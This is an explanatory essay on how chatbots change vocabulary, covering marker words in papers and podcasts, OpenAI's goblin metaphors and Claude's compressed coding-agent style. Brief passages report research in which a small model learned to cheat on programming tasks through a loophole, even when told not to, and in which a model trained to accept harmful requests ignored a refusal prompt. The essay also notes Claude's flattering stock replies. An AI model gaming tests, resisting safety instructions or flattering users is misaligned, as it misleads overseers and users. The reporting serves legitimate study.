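All these figures depend on how often people would have used the words without chatbots, and by the end of 2025 the researchers were projecting this from three-year-old data. They checked their method on simulated texts and recovered the right answer to within two percentage points. But the simulation kept human word use constant, so the check doesn't cover the assumption most likely to fail. The method counts papers as model-edited if their authors start writing "these" or "crucial" more often on their own, and it misses model-edited papers if authors avoid such words. Holzwarth and colleagues believe that both effects are small compared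 with direct editing, and they point out that over 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley reported using models for help with writing.

These counts depend on the assumption that chatbots haven't changed how people write when they write alone. That is probably right for papers published in 2024 or 2025, but it means the counts can't be used to test whether such a change has happened.

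### Podcasts and talks

People have little opportunity to paste a chatbot's words into a conversation. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), one of the first studies of speech, compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference presentations and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both. But presenters often prepare their sentences in advance, and may use a chatbot to do so.

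Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found a similar pattern in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Because such talks are often scripted, they based their main analysis on podcasts. They trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech from the audio with about 90% accuracy, and kept 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours). To find the words ChatGPT favours, they compared texts written by people with versions ChatGPT had edited, and scored every word by how much more common it was in the edited versions.

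To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they then built a comparison called a synthetic control. They took other words that ChatGPT didn't favour and calculated a weighted average of how many episodes contained each one per month. They chose the weights so that this average matched the figures for "delve" as closely as possible before November 2022. After that date, the average shows roughly how often "delve" would have appeared if its use had kept changing in line with the other words. If the average is 1% of episodes and "delve" appears in 1.4%, the estimated effect is a 40% increase.

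The words in the control are not synonyms of "delve". Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation* describes the controls as combinations of synonyms such as "examine" and "explore", but it reported on an earlier version of the study. In the current version, Yakura and colleagues match words by how often people used them and argue against matching by meaning. ChatGPT may also have changed how often people say "explore", in which case "explore" could not be used to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT.

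Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than its synthetic control, an estimate, based on other words, of how common it would have been without ChatGPT. The margin of error ran from 22% to 63%. When the researchers ran the same test on the words in the control group, only about 1% departed from their own controls as much as "delve" did. The increase was 32% in education podcasts, 31% in business podcasts and 9% in a sample from all categories, while in sports podcasts "delve" fell by 7%. Most of the evidence for a change in speech therefore comes from people who talk about science, technology, education or business for an audience.

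Twenty-eight of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their controls. The increase was statistically credible for 13 of them, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase". The other eight became less common, and the decrease was credible for two, including "underscore", even though it is among the words that have increased most in scientific papers.

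*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) used a much smaller collection of 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology. For each podcast, the researchers took the same number of episodes from before and after 2022. They started with 34 words that earlier research had linked to language models, 20 of which occurred in the recordings. The table shows nine.

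| Word | Uses per million words before 2022 | Uses per million words after 2022 | Change | Statistically significant in the study by Anderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.5 | 3.5 | +141% | yes |
| boast | 0.8 | 2.0 | +140% | yes |
| meticulous | 0.5 | 1.0 | +126% | no |
| delve | 2.9 | 4.3 | +47% | no |
| align | 18.8 | 25.6 | +37% | yes |
| significant | 39.7 | 46.6 | +17% | yes |
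| showcase | 1.4 | 1.5 | +6% | no |
| realm | 22.3 | 18.3 | −18% | yes |
| crucial | 19.1 | 14.4 | −25% | yes |

On average, the 20 words became more common by a statistically significant amount, while 87 of their synonyms showed no significant change. But the average gives rare words nearly as much weight as common ones. The combined rate of all 20 words rose only about 4%, from 214 uses per million words before 2022 to 223 afterwards. Several rare words roughly doubled in frequency, while some of the common ones declined.

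The figure for "delve" is close to what Yakura and colleagues found, but it is based on roughly 30 uses before 2022 and 50 afterwards, so it could be due to chance. Even if the increase is real, it amounts to about one extra "delve" per 44 episodes.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the change in speech

Many of these words were already becoming more common before 2022. Comparing two periods can't separate a continuing trend from a new influence, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no estimate of what would have happened without chatbots. They suggest that the words may have been entering a period of rapid natural growth, as "touch base" and "awesome" did in the 2000s. Models might then have adopted an existing trend and accelerated it.

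Another weakness of their comparison is that they matched the number of episodes from each podcast but not the number of words. Lex Fridman's long interviews make up 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards. If his guests use a more formal vocabulary than guests on other shows, some of the words they studied would have become more common in the collection even if no speaker had changed. Changes in topic could also matter, and the researchers note that people may say "align" more often simply because they are discussing how to align AI with human values.

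The synthetic control accounts better for existing trends because the researchers built it to follow each word's earlier course. Yakura and colleagues also tested the timing. They pretended that ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months and measured how the use of words typical of ChatGPT changed over the following year and a half. On average, it barely changed. The increase appeared only when the period they examined reached the real release. A trend that had been building for years would probably have shown up earlier.

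Scripts are harder to rule out as an explanation for the increase. Anderson and colleagues listened to a sample episode of each podcast, but they warn that some episodes contain scripted advertisements or questions that the host wrote in advance. The classifier used by Yakura and colleagues is wrong in about one case in ten. Their measure also counts any episode that contains the word even once, so a host who reads out an introduction promising to "delve into" a topic, then talks freely for an hour, could add to the count without having learned anything from a chatbot. Neither study reliably removed such passages. Scripts could have produced an increase only if they became more common after 2022 or if chatbots wrote a larger share of them, and the second is quite likely.

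Speakers may also have picked up the words indirectly, from abstracts or colleagues. ChatGPT would still be the cause, but the counts can't show how much of the change came from talking with it. It is plausible that people pick up words directly from a chatbot, given the laboratory results already described and an experiment by Yakura and colleagues in which 496 people kept using a chatbot's words after a three-minute distraction.

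On balance, the evidence supports a modest effect on a few dozen words among people who speak publicly about technical subjects.

### Why models overuse these words

Many people suspect that chatbots overuse words such as "delve" because they are trained on human preferences, a process known as learning from human feedback. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for evidence of this in two ways.

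Juzek and Ward first compared two versions of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. Base has only learned to continue text, while Meta trained Instruct further to act as an assistant, partly on human preferences. Juzek and Ward gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. Base used "underscore" 4 times per million words and Instruct 125 times. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51 per million. The exact percentage increase means little because 0.6 per million is about one occurrence in the whole sample, but the direction is clear. Of the 32 words that earlier studies had criticised, Instruct used 28 more often than Base did.

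The overuse therefore seems to arise mostly after the model has learned to continue text. Human preferences may have caused it, but Meta also trained Instruct on example answers and for safety. Juzek and Ward consider these two less likely causes, but comparing two finished models can't separate the effects of the three kinds of training.

They therefore tested whether people prefer texts with these words. For each of 30 research topics, they selected two abstracts of about the same length written by Llama Instruct, one with many of the words it favours and one with few. They excluded abstracts with notorious words such as "realm". They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia, where technology companies often hire workers for this kind of feedback, and asked which abstract in each pair they preferred. After removing almost half of the participants, mostly for failing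 attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants preferred the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

Training can amplify even a slight preference, but it is doubtful that the experiment established one. The test Juzek and Ward rely on treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs, all drawn from the same set of 30. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its estimate is again 52.4%, with a standard error that works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split is within the margin of error. They report very strong significance for this model, but that is for a difference from zero, and the question was whether the preference differs from 50%.

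People chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The word may already have become conspicuous, as Juzek and Ward suggest, though they noticed the pattern only afterwards.

The researchers conclude that human feedback "could be a primary source" of the overuse. The evidence supports little more than that, and the comparison of the two Llama versions is the stronger part of it. A more direct test would train copies of the same model that differ only in whether they learn from human preferences.

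### The rise and fall of "delve"

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked such words over a longer period, using the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. The researchers tested 14,484 common English words, not just those already linked to chatbots, and looked for a change in each word's trend at 2022. They grouped forms such as "delve" and "delves" together.

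One study found that 796 words surged in use, including "underscore", "exhibit" and "emphasize". Another 199 declined, including "good", "show" and "happen". The remaining 71 affected words rose and then fell. The clearest example is "delve", which was almost absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. "Realm" and "intricate" followed the same course.

Bekkerman and colleagues call just over a thousand affected words negligible compared with the tens of millions of different words in the papers. That comparison makes the change look smaller than it is, because a count of every different string of letters and digits in millions of papers includes names, abbreviations and mathematical notation. Of the common words they tested, about 7% were affected. Still, these words make up little of the text. In papers from arXiv, a website where researchers share their work, 20 of the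 surging words rose from 0.11% of the main text in 2015 to 0.25%, or about one word in 400, in 2025. The trend in the variety of words within a passage did not change in 2022 in any of the five fields.

Most of the decline of "delve" has happened since newer models replaced early ones. Bekkerman and colleagues offer two explanations: developers updated the models, and the public came to recognize "delve" as a sign of machine-written text. Some evidence supports both.

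Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 favours "delve" much less than OpenAI's earlier models did. Authors who accept whatever their chatbot suggests would then publish the word less often without thinking about it. Its use in podcasts also peaked around the middle of 2024, about when OpenAI made a newer model, GPT-4o, available for free.

But people seem to have reacted as well. Spoken use of "delve" fell below the synthetic control, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in the sample from all categories. If people had only been meeting the word less often, its use should have drifted back towards its old level. A drop below that level would be expected if speakers had begun to avoid the word. However, the 35% estimate has a wide margin of error, from 7% to 57%, and any control becomes less reliable years after the period it was fitted to. Anderson and colleagues noticed the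 same reversal in PubMed abstracts, where "delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to 15 in early 2025, and suggest that it may now carry a stigma.

The two explanations could be tested on other words. If new models are mainly responsible, all the words those models have dropped should decline, including ones nobody made fun of. If awareness is the main cause, the decline should be steepest for words that people recognise as signs of AI, even where models still favour them. Nobody seems to have made this comparison yet. "Delve" can't distinguish between the explanations because newer models have dropped it and people also recognise it as a sign of AI. In podcasts, the use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" has stayed above that of their controls, so a word can remain elevated even after the attention that "delve" received.

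The fall of "delve" also affects estimates of chatbot use, because a count based on that word will miss an author who deletes it from a chatbot's draft. Kobak and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why their lower bound on chatbot use was about 5% for Britain and about 20% for China and South Korea. Native speakers may use models just as often but be better at spotting and removing words that look out of place.

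### Familiar words and comprehension

None of these studies tested whether readers or listeners understood anything better or worse. Researchers who look for traces of models choose marker words because they fit any topic, and most people who read research papers already know "crucial" and "underscore". A reader may find "these findings underscore" pompous but is unlikely to be confused by it, so most marker words aren't jargon if jargon means words that confuse readers.

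Word counts are also poor at finding terms that might confuse people. Kobak and colleagues excluded words that appeared in fewer than one abstract in 10,000, so they would have missed a term a chatbot had invented for a handful of users. A familiar word with a new meaning is just as hard to find. If people started asking each other for "lack answers", as they can ask Google's models, a count would show only that "lack" had become slightly more common.

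Bekkerman and colleagues measured the number of specialist terms in a paper relative to its vocabulary, which is closer to a measure of jargon. This ratio rose steadily in all five fields, both before and after 2022. More specialist terms could make a paper harder for outsiders to understand or more precise for its intended readers, but the study included no readers from either group.

It is also unclear whether readers benefit when papers from different countries start to sound alike. In 2022, marker words used by Holzwarth and colleagues appeared in 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025, the figures were 96% and 95%. A model may have made some of these papers easier to read by correcting their grammar, and others vaguer by replacing plain verbs with grander ones. Counting marker words does not distinguish between these effects. Researchers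 could test for them by giving people versions of an abstract from before and after a model edited it, and asking what the study found.

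## The goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models

Researchers outside the companies can't see how a model's answers scored in training, so human feedback is only a suspected cause of "delve". OpenAI had those records for another verbal habit, its models' use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of why the habit began. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "brutal little goblin of a dynamic" and, about ovens, "filthy little goblins".

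OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

A rise of 175% means the word appeared 2.75 times as often as before. That could be from 4 mentions per 100,000 responses to 11, or from 4 per 100 to 11, and OpenAI published no figure that shows which is closer. Staff did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time, so the word was probably still rare.

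### Tracing the words to a reward

Users and staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, in early 2026. OpenAI then found that the words were especially common in conversations with users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several optional personalities for ChatGPT. Choosing it added a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The instructions were to be a nerdy, playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

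"Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses therefore contained 33.3% of the mentions, which gives the following ratio of mentions per response:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The average response with the "Nerdy" personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without it. OpenAI argues that a fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. But the ratio doesn't show that training was responsible, because the personality's prompt asks for playful language, and people who choose "Nerdy" may ask more questions about fantasy games.

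The company therefore examined answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals. It used Codex, its agent for writing and running software, to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Because the task was the same, a difference in scores could not come from some tasks being about goblins. The reward signal designed to encourage the "Nerdy" personality stood out. It gave higher scores to outputs containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked.

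That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. The reward may also have favoured a playful tone rather than the words themselves, since an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. The effect on the model would be much the same either way, because training also reinforces words that merely tend to appear in high-scoring answers.

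### How the habit spread beyond "Nerdy"

The reward applied only when the "Nerdy" prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI tracked the words over the course of training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The company concludes that the habit had transferred, and it describes a feedback loop with five steps:

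1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

The fourth step can carry a word from one model to the next. A new model trained on an old model's answers also learns its verbal habits. If the training examples no longer include the prompt that encouraged the habit, they don't show that goblins belonged to one personality. Vocabulary can drift this way when a developer reuses a model's output, even if no user adopts the word or publishes it on a web page.

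OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The data therefore contained the material for the fourth step, but the search can't measure how much that material contributed. A model uses the same parameters to answer with and without a prompt, so reinforcement learning may have changed both kinds of answer directly. To separate the two routes, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model, one without the creature examples, and it has not reported doing so.

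### A test with small models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far a habit of mentioning goblins spreads in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They had a model answer thousands of ordinary user requests with a goblin in every answer, then trained copies of the two models on these examples. Each copy saw one system prompt throughout training. The researchers then counted how often each copy mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others.

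How far the goblin habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. A copy of Qwen3-4B trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's "Nerdy" prompt, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt.

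They also trained some copies in two rounds, first with no system prompt and then with a special one. The figures are averages over three special prompts.

| Training by Zhao and colleagues | Answers with goblins under the special prompt | Answers with goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Special prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then special prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

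Training under a special prompt hardly spread the habit unless the model had already learned it without such a prompt. If larger models behave the same way, it becomes more likely that goblins appear in ordinary chats because goblin answers were reused in general training data.

This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that the words rose in parallel with and without the prompt. OpenAI reported relative increases, and for a word that ordinary answers almost never contain, even 0.4% could be a large increase. Zhao and colleagues also taught the goblin habit with examples, whereas OpenAI's model learned it from a reward. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used rewards to train Qwen3-4B on programming tasks with a loophole that let it cheat. After training, it cheated on 49.8% of tasks under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. A rewarded behaviour can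 evidently spread to other prompts without training on example answers, although the training prompt here was fairly general and described an expert programmer.

### The remedies and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and gremlins less afterwards. OpenAI then removed the reward that favoured creature words, and it filtered training data that contained them. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a "Nerdy" setting, yet according to OpenAI it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. This is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the "Nerdy" prompt.

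Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the creature metaphors immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction against them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted it on his blog: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The instruction makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant to the user's request. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) recounts that OpenAI explained the instruction after people had found it and started talking about it.

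The instruction is a prohibition, and it works only where someone includes it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who enjoy the goblin metaphors. Gizmodo described chat logs posted by a Google employee who used GPT-5.5 through a different program. An agent in those logs had written "goblin" several times in one day.

OpenAI gives no figures on how well the instruction works in Codex. Results on a more serious behaviour suggest that such an instruction may not fully remove a trained habit. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests and then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

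The same researchers also found a way to keep a habit from spreading. While training a model under one prompt, they penalised it for changing how it answered without any prompt. For Qwen3-4B trained under "You are a helpful assistant", the share of answers mentioning goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the share under the training prompt stayed at about 60%. A developer could in principle use this method to keep a playful personality without spreading its vocabulary to answers given under other prompts. Nobody has shown that it works for a model the size of GPT-5.5.

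### Checks from outside the company

OpenAI investigated its own product and has not released the responses or scores behind its figures, so outsiders can't recalculate them. Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, provides some independent evidence of the habit itself. It plotted creature words in its own traffic and said the plot confirmed the pattern. It also noted that it did not instruct GPT-5.5 to avoid these words.

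*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post that quotes Arena's statement, describes a less successful attempt to find the goblins. Its author spent about an hour giving short prompts to five OpenAI models, ten times each. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" every time. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", it said "garden" nine times, whereas the older GPT-5.2 said "goblin" eight times. The author took the results as evidence that human feedback was not the cause, and thought a habit that coding sometimes brings out was more likely. OpenAI's report later traced the goblins to a reward.

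One-word answers are a poor test for a habit of using goblin metaphors, because they have no room for a metaphor. The author also asked an open question about fantasy and adventure, and GPT-5.5 mentioned no goblins in ten answers. But if one answer in 100 mentioned a goblin, someone who reads hundreds of answers a week would notice, while a sample of ten would contain none about 90% of the time.

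A comment under the post suggests that users can also reinforce this trained habit within a conversation, though it is a single anecdote. The commenter had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and told it that he liked its goblins, after which they appeared in every other reply.

### Whether people took up the words

OpenAI counted words in the model's responses but reported nothing about users' language. People may have started calling their software bugs goblins, as some podcasters apparently started to say "delve". The company could look for an effect by checking whether the messages of people who chose "Nerdy" changed afterwards more than other users' messages did over the same period. A study that started now would have to account for the publicity, because by May 2026 anyone who followed AI news had read about the goblins, even if the model had never mentioned one to them. Another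 commenter on the forum post calls GPT-5 a "research goblin", but he got the phrase from a person on social media.

The words themselves are also unlikely to confuse anyone, since programmers were blaming mysterious faults on gremlins long before chatbots. But readers may lose information, because "a brutal little goblin of a dynamic" conveys that something is bad without explaining what.

### Later models

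OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked in April that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins", Mother Jones reported. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, after the company had found the cause, so it should be a good test of whether filtering the data and correcting the reward worked. But follow-up counts are hard to find. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for any developer's newest models.

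They recommend recording both the share of responses that contain an expression and the share in which it is unnecessary. The second share matters more for goblins, because a model that avoided the word when a user asked about a fantasy novel would score well on the first but be less useful. Wu and colleagues found a complaint from a user who thought GPT-6 Astra's prose was denser and harder to read than that of earlier versions.

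## The compressed English of coding agents

Goblin metaphors are easy to read, but in 2026 programmers had more trouble with the reports of coding agents, language models that write and run software over many steps and then summarize their work for the user. Many complaints were about Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. People nicknamed its style "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as very concise statements that use compact technical vocabulary to express fairly complicated relationships.

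Claude borrows many of its terms from technical fields. It uses "load-bearing" for something that other things depend on, "gated on" for something that must wait for a condition, and "seam" for a place where two parts of a program meet. It also stacks nouns and leaves out connecting words such as "because". During a long job it makes up labels for things, which can appear unexplained in its report.

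Some people also use the name for Claude's stock phrases, such as "honest caveat" and "it's not X, it's Y", which irritate readers but rarely confuse them.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes more plainly, according to a summary of a UserMag newsletter article by the Spanish technology site Xataka. Deng told UserMag that Codex was gradually starting to sound a little like Claude Code. That is one person's impression, but if he is right, a quirk in Anthropic's training can't fully explain this style.

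### One sentence in plain English

In June 2026, a user of Claude Code quoted the beginning of a sentence that had led them to change the agent's default instructions: "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link…" A plausible translation is: "Limit how long the program waits for the code that runs when a study starts or ends. Otherwise, a study that has stopped responding can prevent the link from opening." The translation has 30 words, compared with 12 in the original. The table shows what a reader needs to make this translation.

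| Words in Claude's sentence | What the reader has to know or work out |
|---|---|
| "Cap" | To cap something is to set an upper limit. The sentence doesn't specify whether to limit the waiting time, the number of attempts or something else. |
| "study" | In this project, a study is something that the software starts and stops. |
| "lifecycle" | The lifecycle of a study is the series of stages from its start to its end. |
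| "handlers" | A handler is a piece of code that runs when a particular event happens. |
| "hung" | A hung process has stopped responding but has not ended. |
| "wedge" | To wedge something is to get it stuck so that it can't continue. |
| "the deep-link" | A deep link opens a particular place inside an app or website. The reader has to know which link Claude means. |

A reader who knows all this still has to work out how a study can block a link. Presumably the program waits for the handlers before it opens the link, and the handlers wait for the study, so a study that never responds would keep the link from opening. This is also the best reason to think that "cap" refers to time. Someone who works on the program every day could fill in these steps within seconds, but a programmer from another company might know every technical term and still not know which link has the problem.

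### Borrowed terms, coined labels and compressed syntax

Claude borrowed "hung", "wedge" and "deep-link" from programmers, so a reader can look them up, and only has to do it once. Looking up a term helps less when Claude uses it loosely. A load-bearing wall holds up part of a building, and a programmer can usefully call a line of code load-bearing if it looks unnecessary but other code relies on it. Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, notes that users have seen the word applied to functions, paragraphs and, in one secondhand report, fictional characters. He argues that a metaphor used for everything no longer distinguishes anything. A reader who looks up "load-bearing" still can't tell whether Claude means that something else depends on a paragraph or only that the paragraph is important.

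Readers can't look up a coined label in a dictionary. The user who quoted the sentence about studies also received a message that began "This is a real fleet-storm collapse", a phrase Claude seems to have coined, even though the instructions by then asked for plain English. "Collapse" probably means merging a storm of alerts into one, because the next sentence recommended sending one alert instead of many when most of the fleet gets worse at the same time. A colleague who received only the first sentence would lack that context and might reasonably conclude that a fleet of machines had collapsed.

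"The ice skater" in the tangram experiment was equally obscure to outsiders, but the matcher had accepted the name before the director relied on it. A coding agent can introduce a label midway through an hour's work, when nobody is there to accept or question it. The user who reads the report afterwards is worse off than the overhearers in Schober and Clark's experiment, who heard the earlier rounds.

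Ordinary words cause the same trouble when they refer to something the reader hasn't seen. The same user found that when Claude revised a document, it tended to describe its corrections instead of writing a document that made sense on its own. One new heading was "the Cause and the Lever Were Misstated". Anyone who hadn't read the first version wouldn't know what it had stated. The user replaced the heading with one that gave the finding.

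With compressed syntax, a reader may know every word and still not know how the words are related. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers using one of its models, explains how to discourage what it calls arrow chains, such as "A → B → fails". The first arrow could mean that A causes B, that A calls on B to do something, or that A comes before B. Stacked nouns can also be ambiguous. "Study-lifecycle handlers" has only one sensible reading, but "fleet-storm collapse" has at least two. An expert will often guess the missing relation correctly, but one who guesses wrong may not notice, because the sentence seemed clear.

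### The count of "load-bearing"

Jadhav traces the complaints about "load-bearing" to Opus 4.7, a Claude model that users began to criticise for the word in April 2026. One user counted 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in text from the previous version, Opus 4.6, and 12.0 in text from Opus 4.7, or about one every 830 words. The Opus 4.7 rate is nearly ten times the rate at which the assistant version of Llama used "underscore" in Juzek and Ward's study.

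This is weak evidence for such a precise figure. A rate of 0.5 per 10,000 words is one occurrence in 20,000 words, so unless the user counted a lot of text, the figure for Opus 4.6 rests on a handful of occurrences. Two or three more would have made the factor of 24 much smaller. The two versions may also have worked on different tasks, and "load-bearing" is more likely to come up when discussing a program's structure than when renaming a file. Finally, the user counted a word that people had already noticed. Any model will use a few words unusually often in a given sample by chance, so counting a word because it seemed overused tends to exaggerate the change.

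Jadhav agrees that one person's count is weak evidence, but he considers the complaints consistent enough to put the jump beyond doubt. They do make an increase very likely, but they can't show how large it was. Some complaints may also have prompted others, because people notice a word more once someone has pointed it out. A Hacker News discussion about how to stop "load-bearing" attracted 229 comments, and its readers were then more likely to notice the word.

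Claude's earlier habit of saying "You're absolutely right!" followed a similar course. In July 2025, a user filed a bug report because Claude Code had given that reply to "Yes please", although the user had made no claim. By early September, someone had set up a website that counted the phrase. At the end of that month, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained to flatter users less, and by the new year people were complaining about other words. Jadhav says he can't prove that the release ended the phrase. "Load-bearing" has lasted longer, and users still reported it in the later models Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

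Some of Claude Code's odd vocabulary comes from people rather than a model. While the agent works, the screen shows a verb such as "Flibbertigibbeting" or "Moonwalking", which the software picks at random from a human-written list of about 185. Fans have compiled a dictionary of these verbs, and nobody files bug reports about them. Jadhav attributes the lack of bug reports to control, because users can replace the list with a setting but have no such setting for a trained habit. Another difference is that users don't have to understand "Flibbertigibbeting" to get work done.

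### Proposed causes

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an investigation of Claudish like OpenAI's of the goblins, so every explanation of the style rests on weaker evidence. If "load-bearing" did become much more common between two versions, something in training probably changed, since people gave long jobs to both, but the increase doesn't show what changed.

Anthropic links this style to long stretches of work without a human reader. It warns that Fable 5's writing can become hard to follow after many tool calls (requests by the model to run a program or open a file). The problems it lists are shorthand with arrows, overly technical phrasing and references to thinking that the user never saw. Anthropic can observe far more of the model's work than any user can, so its account is the best available evidence about when the problem occurs, but the company has not published counts.

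The way agents work may explain this. The model's earlier notes stay in the text it works from, so it still has the explanation for a label from an hour ago, while the user, who hasn't read the notes, does not. Models also tend to continue in the style of the text before them, and hundreds of clipped notes provide a strong example to follow. Both points are conjecture. A possible counterexample is "fleet-storm collapse", which the user received after only one turn of conversation, though one turn with an agent can include dozens of tool calls.

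Others suspect that the style developed for exchanges between agents. Xataka describes Claudish as a set of structures optimised for agents to understand. Anthropic says that Fable 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at delegating work to subagents (separate copies of a model that handle parts of a task) and at communicating with them. If training rewarded completed tasks and nobody read the messages between agents, nothing would have pushed the model to keep those messages readable, and the habit could then have spread to its reports. But Anthropic's guide does not describe the training, so this too is conjecture. It also assumes that agents work at least as well from Claudish as from plain English. Researchers could test that by giving subagents the same instructions in both styles and comparing how many tasks they complete.

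The evidence that preference training causes this style is mostly about models agreeing with users, not about jargon. Jadhav cites research that Anthropic published in 2023, in which people comparing two answers tended to prefer the one that agreed with them. This helps explain "You're absolutely right!" but not "gated on". Some users suggest that technical language makes an answer look more accurate to the people who rate it. Others object that a style so widely disliked is unlikely to have come from human preferences. But a rater who sees "load-bearing" once may find it apt, even if it becomes annoying with repetition. Nobody has shown that raters prefer Claudish, and when Juzek and Ward tested an earlier set of overused words, they found a preference too small to distinguish from none.

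The user who complained about documents that describe their own corrections has a more specific guess, which assumes that Anthropic trains Claude mainly on changes to code. A list of changes is useful to programmers, who want to know exactly what changed in a file, but the reader of a revised document usually wants the current conclusion. The guess is plausible for that one habit, but it has no direct evidence either.

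Claudish may also be short because it packs more information into each word. Deng points out that Claude can draw on precise terms from more technical communities than any individual could. "Wedge" in the sentence about studies does replace a longer phrase. But that sentence is also shorter than its translation partly because it leaves out information, such as what to limit. The reader has to infer this and might get it wrong.

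Claudish can also be longer than plain English. In an example from Xataka, the message is simply that the data are correct but the format is hard to read. Fable's version begins with "the honest form is asymmetric" (translated from the Spanish), then gives the message, then repeats it in fragments. Efficient compression would not predict this repetition and preamble. They look more like a habit of style, so the long sentences and the short ones may have different causes.

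### Signs of uptake

Deng built a translator after he noticed Claude's expressions in his own speech and in that of other people in technology. He now catches himself describing things as "[something]-gated" or "byte-identical", which means that two files match in every byte. His translator converts Claudish into ordinary English and comes with a dictionary. It runs on ProgramAsWeights, a project from his research group that turns written instructions into small neural networks on the user's own computer. The University of Waterloo reports that the translator received over a million views on X. People viewed it out of curiosity or amusement, so the count doesn't measure how many of them speak this way.

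In an article republished by Mint, The Wall Street Journal interviewed several people who had caught themselves sounding like chatbots. Sara Wimmercranz, an investor in Stockholm, opened a work meeting by announcing that it was not a morning meeting but a reset. Will Barnett, a recruiter in the San Francisco Bay Area, edits messages he wrote himself so that they sound less like AI. Deepan Mehta, who runs a startup, marks an office whiteboard whenever someone uses AI-like language, including "load-bearing", "smoking gun", "genuinely" and strange hyphenated compounds. Whoever has the most marks at the end of the week pays for drinks.

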